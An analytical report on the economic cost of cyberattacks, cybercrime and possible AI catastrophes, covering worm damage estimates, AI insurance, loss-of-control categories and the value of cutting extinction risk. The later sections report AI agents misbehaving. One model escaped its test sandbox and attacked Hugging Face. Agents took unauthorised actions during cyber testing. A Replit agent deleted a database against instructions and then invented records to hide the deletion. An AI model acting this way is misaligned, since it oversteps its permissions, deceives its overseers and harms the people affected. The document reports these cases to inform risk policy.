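NotPetya started in Ukraine and wiped computers at companies around the world. The British and American governments blamed Russia, according to Fortune (2018), and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) found only one academic study that estimates the damage and explains its method. (A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself.) The study added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. It then compared companies that did business with those firms to similar companies that did not, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12 billion today.

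That total could be too high or too low. Lost revenue usually overstates lost output, partly because rival firms pick up some of the sales. But the study leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including them would raise the total to about $17 billion.

A rougher method gives a world total of only $2.6 billion. It starts with the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP, or about $1,100 per infected computer, and adjusts that amount for income per person in each affected country. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary", so something near $10 billion remains the best guess. Losses that companies had disclosed by late 2017 set a lower limit of $1.2 billion, according to a tally cited in the Council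 on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, but it shows how much a failure in widely used software can cost. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The worldwide loss was presumably larger.

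Few other incidents have cost even $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, another worm from 2017, cost $1 billion to $4 billion. They also cite a US government review of other large attacks, where the most expensive was a breach of the federal personnel office that cost $760 million.

### The yearly cost of all cybercrime

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from three parts:

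- **Businesses and public bodies, $200 billion.** In a British government survey, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. About 16 percent of those suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 for every business in the country. The researchers multiply this by 3 to include lesser incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector and by 32 to get from Britain to the world.
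- **Individuals, $200 billion.** A survey of about 10,000 American adults found an average yearly loss of $49 from six kinds of online crime. The researchers adjust for inflation, assume that the six kinds make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals, and scale the result up to the world economy.
- **Defence, $100 billion.** Market-research firms put yearly spending on cybersecurity at $155 billion to $244 billion. The researchers take $200 billion and assume that half of it pays for responding to incidents, which the estimate for businesses already includes.

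Several of these multipliers are guesses. If each business's worst incident were its only loss, the business total would fall to about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected business typically reports were as bad as its worst, the total would rise to about $1.2 trillion. The multiplier for the public sector looks too high, because it counts all government spending, including pensions and benefits. The estimate for individuals may be too low. Lukosiute and her co-authors report that the six surveyed crimes had shrunk to 14 percent of the total by 2024. Using that share would raise that estimate to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion.

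The estimate is meant to exclude revenue that firms lose while their systems are down, which made up most of NotPetya's measured cost. It also excludes stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, deaths and harm to national security. On the other hand, much of what individuals lose is a transfer to the criminals rather than lost output.

Other evidence also suggests that worldwide losses are in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Victims, mostly American, reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the world total would be about $630 billion if victims reported a tenth of their losses, or $70 billion if they reported nine-tenths. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites research suggesting that scammers alone took more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25.

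Some published figures are much larger. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybersecurity Ventures and World Economic Forum On The Global Cost of Cybercrime* (2026) repeats a claim that cybercrime was on track to cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 8 percent of this year's world output. Lukosiute and her co-authors warn that security companies have a commercial reason to publish high numbers.

They also reject using a 2018 RAND report, which gives estimates of up to $22.5 trillion, as a measure of actual losses. RAND's researchers estimated how much value was exposed to attack, and one of their models included assets that no hacker could damage, such as a cornfield.

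### What AI could add in a year

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20 percent increase would add $100 billion. That equals the larger of Karnofsky's two damage thresholds, but he was describing a single catastrophe, and the added losses would be the sum of many small crimes. The increase would also be hard to detect, because the uncertainty about the total is several times larger.

Anterola and colleagues modelled the increase in July 2026. They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and calculated for each one

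added loss = extra attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The main calculation is for a case where the public could use, without special safeguards, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026. The table shows six of the ten kinds.

| Kind of attack | Yearly attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
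|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware at large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attack through a software supplier | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
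| National-scale attack | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |
| All ten kinds | | | | | $67.9 billion |

To keep the added loss below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of what they would have with public release. The $500 billion baseline is uncertain, and across its interval the limit ranges from 0.7 to 7 percent. Under the model's assumptions, safety filters alone would leave $39 billion of added loss, while restricting access to vetted customers would leave about $0.3 billion.

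Anterola and colleagues call these inputs illustrative because they chose most of them by judgement. They adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack until the losses without AI added up to $500 billion, so matching that total is no evidence that any of the figures is right. They also have no measurements of how well vetting or filters keep criminals out.

Some of the model's rows conflict with the historical record. Without AI, the model has about six successful infrastructure attacks a year costing $3 billion each, and about one national-scale attack a year costing $10 billion. NotPetya may be the only attack that has ever cost as much as $10 billion.

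The total also depends little on AI's ability to complete a simulated break-in from start to finish, which the researchers use to represent its progress. If a model never completed one, the added loss would still be about $50 billion, because most of it comes from assumed increases in simple crimes.

The calculation could also underestimate losses, because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rate with ransomware at large firms from 50 to 60 percent, losses in that row alone would grow by another $20 billion.

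The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Account takeovers add $19.2 billion to the model's total, but that is the sum of about 1.9 million thefts of $10,000 each. The model's inputs imply that AI would add an attack costing $3 billion or more only about once in 380 years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between their total and a single-incident benchmark, and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference. For a fairer comparison with the law, they would need to estimate the yearly chance that a single attack does more than $1 billion in damage.

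Total yearly losses can still matter for policy. Lukosiute and her co-authors point out that the European Union's code of practice asks companies to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks but doesn't clearly require the damage to come from one event. A company could therefore have a duty to limit a rise in ordinary cybercrime even if no single crime is catastrophic.

### What a trillion-dollar attack would require

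The most expensive attack in Anterola and colleagues' model costs $10 billion, so the model can't be used to estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar attack. Halstead and Righetti considered how much worse the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 could have been. A researcher found a way to stop WannaCry within about seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst version of either attack could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

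A simple extrapolation gives a far larger loss. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, so another 12 hours at that rate would have infected about 250 million computers. If the cost had grown in proportion, the loss would have been $2.2 trillion. Halstead and Righetti consider this too high. It implies a loss of nearly $9,000 per computer, even for old home laptops, and it would only be possible if most owners of vulnerable machines had not installed the available fix.

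NotPetya wiped a tenth of Ukraine's computers, according to one Ukrainian official, and the finance minister claimed that it cost the country 0.5 percent of GDP. If every country lost the same share, the world would lose about $630 billion at today's output. Even a worldwide attack as severe as the one on Ukraine might therefore cost less than a trillion dollars.

An attack would probably have to stop many firms at once to cause more than $1 trillion in losses, because customers could otherwise turn to competitors. An attack that stopped 5 percent of world output would have to last about eight weeks to cost $1 trillion, assuming firms never made up the lost work.

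Recovery from a trillion-dollar attack would also have to be slow. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, and the crashed computers still had their data. If the worldwide cost was twice the $5.4 billion estimated for large American companies, it came to about $1,300 per computer. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infection, probably in large part because it destroyed data and victims had to rebuild their systems. A trillion-dollar attack would have to hit about as many computers as CrowdStrike's update did, or more, and do damage as lasting as NotPetya's.

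So many firms would most likely fail together through a system they share, such as a cloud provider, a payments network or the power grid. According to a report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the American grid would black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Even if all work in the affected area stopped, the lost output would be about $180 billion, not counting deaths or damaged equipment. The blackout would have to last more than five weeks for lost output alone to reach $1 trillion. Lloyd's $3.5 trillion payments scenario also depends on losses that continue long after the initial outage.

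Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that large numbers of AI agents acting together might take control of the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars" of harm. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that some security practitioners disagreed. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". But many people inside AI companies expect a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack on financial services, internet access, power or water.

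Amodei's figure is at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya and above Halstead and Righetti's worst case for the 2017 worms. A loss that large is conceivable, since agents that could find new flaws and adapt to defences might do more damage than a worm with fixed instructions. But they would need to disable systems faster than people could isolate and restore them, and to keep doing so for weeks. Amodei knows more than most outsiders about what unreleased models can do, but Notch's company has no obvious commercial reason to play down attacks, because it sells protection against them.

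Two of the six AI capabilities that Karnofsky proposed as tripwires concern cyberattacks: greatly strengthening the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws. The loss record supports his view that the case for very high damage is weaker for software flaws than for biological weapons, since no cyberattack has caused losses as large as those from COVID-19. Engineers can also disconnect an infected computer and reinstall its software, and no comparable fix exists for an infected person.

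### What changed in 2026

The strongest new evidence is about the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues collected results from the institute and from OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Attempts that completed all 32 |
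|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o's average comes from runs with a tenth of the computing budget, so the table somewhat overstates the improvement since 2024. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Still, no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack, and OpenAI has since given its newer model Astra a higher cyber rating than GPT-5.5.

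Success on a simulated network does not translate directly into successful crimes, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into real systems. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The AI Security Institute later reported 19 cases in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people or organisations during cyber testing. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off, accounted for the other two.

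These intrusions have no widely accepted damage figure, so they can't yet be compared with NotPetya in dollars. But they weaken the assumption that AI increases cyber risk only by helping human criminals. If agents can start attacks that nobody asked for, the number of people willing to attack no longer limits the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues' model adds a fixed percentage to existing attempts, so its estimate could then be far too low.

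Limacher (2026) reports in *AI Worms* that, by the end of July, nobody had documented an AI-driven worm outside a laboratory. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of Toronto have built a prototype but kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

Halstead and Righetti estimated AI's effect by surveying about 20 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, beginning in July 2025. They described a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do the hardest part of building a destructive worm within three months. In the default version, the AI model is free to download and has no safeguards. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

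The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They think the condition has not yet been met, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards when they wrote, but they can't rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability would meet it. Even if the condition were met, the survey results suggest expected losses in the tens of billions of dollars, which falls far short of showing that a trillion-dollar attack is likely.

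### How much AI helps defenders

AI can help companies find and fix the same flaws that it helps attackers find. Anterola and colleagues don't subtract this benefit to defenders from their central estimate of $67.9 billion in harm from attackers. The total would fall to about $43 billion if better defences prevented half of the added losses from the simpler attacks, and to about $18 billion if they prevented all of them.

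Lukosiute and her co-authors expect the gains to be uneven, because large firms and rich countries do most of the security spending. Suppose large firms lose $60 billion a year to attacks and small organisations lose $40 billion. If AI cuts the first figure by 30 percent and raises the second by 60 percent, large firms save $18 billion but small organisations lose another $24 billion, so total losses rise by $6 billion.

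This unevenness may matter less for the largest attacks. Cloud providers and payment networks have big security teams and can afford the best models, so AI may strengthen some of the shared systems whose failure would cost the most. Hospitals, local water companies and small suppliers have fewer of these resources, and some of them provide services that other organisations can't easily replace.

Developers can favour defenders by giving them a new model first. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving defenders a model four months before it became free to download. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months was long enough. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months before the first attack and more than three months before the second, but many organisations had not installed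 the update. AI that finds flaws faster will prevent little damage at such organisations unless it also helps their staff install the fixes.

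## AI harms with no record of past losses

Pandemics and large cyberattacks have happened before, so researchers can start from what they cost. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as placing orders or changing software, with little human oversight. Insurers who cover damage by these agents have much less data. Most recorded losses are small and recent, and the technology changes faster than the records build up.

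Suppose one in every 1,000 customers makes a $1 million claim each year. The expected loss is $1,000 per customer, and the insurer charges somewhat more. This pricing method works only if next year's AI agents behave much like last year's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. By the end of a one-year policy, a customer's agents might handle tasks eight times as long as when the insurer set the price.

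In the little data available, reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Meanwhile, the worst single losses grew. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but an insurer could receive fewer claims per customer and still face a greater risk of very large ones.

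Even after a loss, the cause can be hard to establish. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. The agent left few records of what it did, and it might act differently if put in the same situation again.

### A $100 billion accident that costs trillions

Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct losses and then costs the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years. Afterward, insurers stop covering AI, companies that can't get cover stop using it, regulators tighten restrictions, and investors withdraw their money.

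The $100 billion figure is an assumed starting point, and the paper leaves detailed AI catastrophe scenarios to future research. For losses in the trillions, it refers to two older cyber scenarios, on the grounds that an AI catastrophe might resemble a cyber one. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (2014) describes the sabotage of software that many of the world's largest companies rely on. The centre developed the other scenario, a cyberattack on the American power grid, with Lloyd's in 2015. That attack would cost the United States $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

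Both scenarios predate today's AI agents, so neither could include companies abandoning them. The paper therefore takes the size of the loss from one chain of events but attributes the loss to another.

The paper's main historical comparison suggests a total far below $3 trillion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airliners until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues put the total cost at about $150 billion in today's money, 2.7 times the direct loss of $56 billion in lives and property. At that ratio, an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct losses would cost $270 billion in total. A $3 trillion total would require a ratio of 30.

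The 2008 financial crisis is a better precedent for a ratio that high. In July 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve cited estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion for losses on risky American mortgages. The mortgage losses turned out to be larger, but the lost output came to many trillions of dollars, because the losses hit banks that the rest of the economy borrowed from. Losses from an AI disaster might spread in a similar way if lenders and shareholders had put large sums into AI companies.

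Another check comes from the IMF's estimate, cited by Trout and colleagues, that AI could raise US GDP by up to 5.4 percent over ten years. If the gain built up evenly, it would total about $2.6 trillion over the first five years. A disaster that wiped out the entire gain for those years would cost that much, and one that halved it would cost $1.3 trillion. Lost gains could therefore reach a trillion dollars, but "several trillion" requires either an almost complete halt to AI use or a recession as well.

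The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), has a commercial interest in these figures. It gains if businesses believe both that AI is dangerous without insurance and that certification makes it insurable. The paper's lead author and three co-authors work there, and two of the four are among the founders pictured in Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The paper discloses the connection where it compares AIUC's safety standard with rival standards. Its many co-authors also include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though being listed does not mean that they endorse every claim.

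AIUC's interest matters more for another of its estimates, that poor insurance could cost the United States $200 billion in output. The company scaled the IMF's 5.4 percent by a score for how ready a country is for AI, then compared a score of 0.71 with one of 0.79, assuming insurers could make that much difference. The arithmetic is correct, but the $200 billion follows directly from the two scores AIUC chose.

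### Insurers are leaving AI out of their policies

More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers are now trying to remove that exposure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests.

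According to CSIS, insurers struggle with AI mainly because they don't know how large a loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they can't see how customers use AI. Many customers may also have losses at the same time, because three companies supply the models behind over 80 percent of business deployments. One faulty update could lead thousands of customers to file claims in the same week.

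CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, is working out which policies would pay for losses from AI. Its *AI Catastrophe Risk* sorts events into six families, including harmful output, physical accidents, deliberate attacks and the failure of a shared supplier. It then considers how each could lead to claims under cyber, crime, product liability and other policies. Insurers need this information to add up their exposure, because a single AI failure could trigger several policies that they priced separately.

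Some companies sell insurance against AI harms, but the amounts covered are tiny compared with a $100 billion loss. The table combines figures from CSIS and from Trout and colleagues.

| Cover | Amount | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies, per customer | $25–50 million | 0.025–0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported total cover | About $300 million | 0.3% |
| US nuclear accidents, private insurers and industry pool | About $13.5 billion | 13.5% |
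| Rough limit of what private insurers could bear | $50 billion | 50% |

Anthropic gives a similar warning in its stock-market listing documents, which it filed on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic as saying that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, to cover. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $100 billion in damages would take all of its revenue for about three years.

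The passage is weak evidence about how likely or large such an incident would be. Companies list risks in these filings partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding them, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. But it shows that victims should not count on insurance to pay them. If neither an insurer nor the company can pay, the victims or taxpayers bear the loss.

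Some people in the industry don't think AI needs separate insurance. Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh considers AI a new way of causing familiar kinds of harm, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Digi24. This view is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, because a professional liability policy could cover that, but less convincing for an AI agent that injures someone, because cyber policies usually exclude bodily harm.

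Insurers can sometimes price a risk despite a short record of losses. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers had priced nuclear incidents remarkably accurately with very little data, and credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants. Insurers could similarly test a customer's AI agents before setting a price. But private insurers cover only about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, so their success is weak evidence that they could price a catastrophe.

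### Three degrees of losing control

A loss of control is an event in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that published definitions disagree even on whether control can be regained. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales from 0 to 100, one for severity and one for how hard the harm is to stop, and used economic impact as a proxy. They then divided the scenarios into three degrees:

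- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. One example might be the Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain. AI agents that kept disrupting banks for weeks while engineers tried to shut them down would probably qualify.
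- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A deviation causes losses below the economic threshold in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which American security agencies use to identify disasters of national importance. The 2011 version set that threshold at $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes and floods. If the threshold for AI is similar, the middle category runs from incidents that cost a few hundred million dollars to ones that cost trillions. That range is too broad to guide spending, though the category may help officials decide which incidents deserve a national response.

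Economic impact is also a poor proxy for some of the worst outcomes. If AI systems gradually took over most important decisions and people could not take them back, the economy might grow quickly throughout, and a measure based on lost output would show no harm. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain. They also did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios are.

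### Stolen elections and automated research

Karnofsky gave no dollar figure for AI that manipulates elections, because the damage is mainly political and hard to price. If AI-written propaganda changes who wins, the losing side's voters are worse off, but the winner's supporters may think they have gained. Subtracting those gains from the losses would miss the main harm, which is that voters did not really choose their government. That harm exists even if the winner governs well.

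If AI manipulation ended a democracy, part of the damage could be measured. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 percent in the long run. If losing democracy had the opposite effect on the United States, the country would eventually lose over $6 trillion a year at today's output. But the estimate comes mostly from much poorer countries, and few manipulated elections would end democracy. The figure also leaves out the loss of freedom, which most people would care about more than the lost income.

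AI that automates AI research is hard to price for a different reason, which is that its harm is indirect. It could quickly produce models with other dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards ready. Its damage is therefore the added risk of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, minus any benefit from faster work on defences. Adding a separate dollar figure for automated research to the estimates for those risks would count some losses twice.

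### What reducing the risk of extinction would be worth

No sum of money could compensate for human extinction, but people can still decide how much to spend on making it less likely. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes up this question in *How much should we spend to reduce AI's existential risk?* (2025). A simple way to answer it uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). If *p* is the reduction in each person's risk of death and *y* is yearly output per person, the share of output worth spending each year for *n* years is

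*s* = VSL × *p* / (*y* × *n*)

The US health department uses a VSL of $14.1 million, and American output is about $95,000 per person (neither input is Jones's). At those values, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next 20 years would be worth $141,000 per person, or about one and a half years of output. Spread over the 20 years, that is 7.4 percent of GDP, or $2.4 trillion, a year. This estimate ignores discounting and counts only American lives.

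No known programme could remove the whole risk, so the table shows what partial reductions would be worth each year.

| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Programme removes a tenth of the risk | Programme removes half of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $24 billion (0.07% of GDP) | $120 billion (0.4%) |
| 1% | $240 billion (0.7%) | $1.2 trillion (3.7%) |
| 10% | $2.4 trillion (7.4%) | $12 trillion (37%) |

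The largest figures are not credible, because the VSL breaks down for such large changes in risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model and gets a higher estimate. It finds that even if the risk is about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding extinction. The paper's baseline assumes that if AI doesn't cause extinction, it will raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, so extinction would also mean losing a very rich future. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but the 10 percent measures the value of removing the risk completely, not how much extra spending would reduce it.

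One objection to calculating an expected loss from extinction is that nobody knows its probability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that people struggle to estimate the chances of unprecedented events. A hundredfold difference in the estimated probability changes the expected loss a hundredfold.

The calculation is still useful in reverse, to find how much a programme must cut the risk to justify its cost. A programme that costs $10 billion a year for 20 years is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 24,000. A government can ask whether a programme could plausibly do that without knowing whether the total risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. But it has no way to check the answer afterwards, so supporters of almost any programme, even a useless one, could claim that it passes.

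The calculation also counts only people alive today, and ARCHES observes that risk assessments rarely include future generations. About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, 130 billion will be born over the next 1,000 years, or 16 times the present population. Counting their lives equally would make preventing extinction about 17 times as valuable. Discounting future lives at 3 percent a year would raise the value by only about 50 percent, although it is hard to see why a life should matter less because it starts later.

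Some philosophers argue that people who are never born lose nothing, in which case they add nothing to the total. Others think the loss of everyone who could have lived is the worst thing about extinction. The VSL can't settle this, since it measures what living people will pay for their own safety. For anyone who thinks future lives are worth having, the table gives a minimum for the loss, and a programme that is worthwhile for people alive today is even more worthwhile.

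### Deciding without a dollar figure

Governments sometimes ban an activity instead of estimating its damage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing such weapons, whatever the expected damage from an attack. A ban works well when an activity has almost no legitimate use and is easy to define. Automated AI research could also speed up medicine and safety work, and it is hard to define because researchers already use AI for part of their work. Political persuasion is hard to ban too, since campaigns legitimately persuade people. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where the manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so officials still have to judge whether the harm is significant.

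Another option is to rate severity without using money. The International Nuclear Event Scale gives accidents a level from 1 to 7, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The level depends on both the radiation released and the safety systems that failed, so a near miss can receive a rating. A similar scale for AI could separately record how many people an incident affected, whether anyone died, and how hard it was to reverse. A manipulated election would then get a high rating for people affected and zero for deaths.

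Such a scale would be good for reporting incidents and spotting trends, but less useful for deciding how much to spend. If one safeguard prevents a level 5 incident and another prevents three level 4 incidents, the levels are enough to choose the first, but not to tell whether either is worth $1 billion. Combining the separate ratings into one number would also require choosing weights, which is much like choosing prices.

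With capability thresholds, a company doesn't have to estimate the harm from each new model it builds. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for automated AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion, including political manipulation, and left it to other company policies, such as limits on political campaigning. A stolen election, however serious, might not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. How a company defines severe harm can therefore affect which AI abilities it tracks.

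Capability thresholds are also harder to set for loss of control, because researchers don't yet know which abilities would make it possible. For this reason, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what AI systems can access. A company might let an agent read its payment records but not move money, or keep it out of power stations. These limits reduce the possible damage from any failure, whether from a hidden goal or an ordinary bug. They also make the agent less useful, so companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to loosen them.
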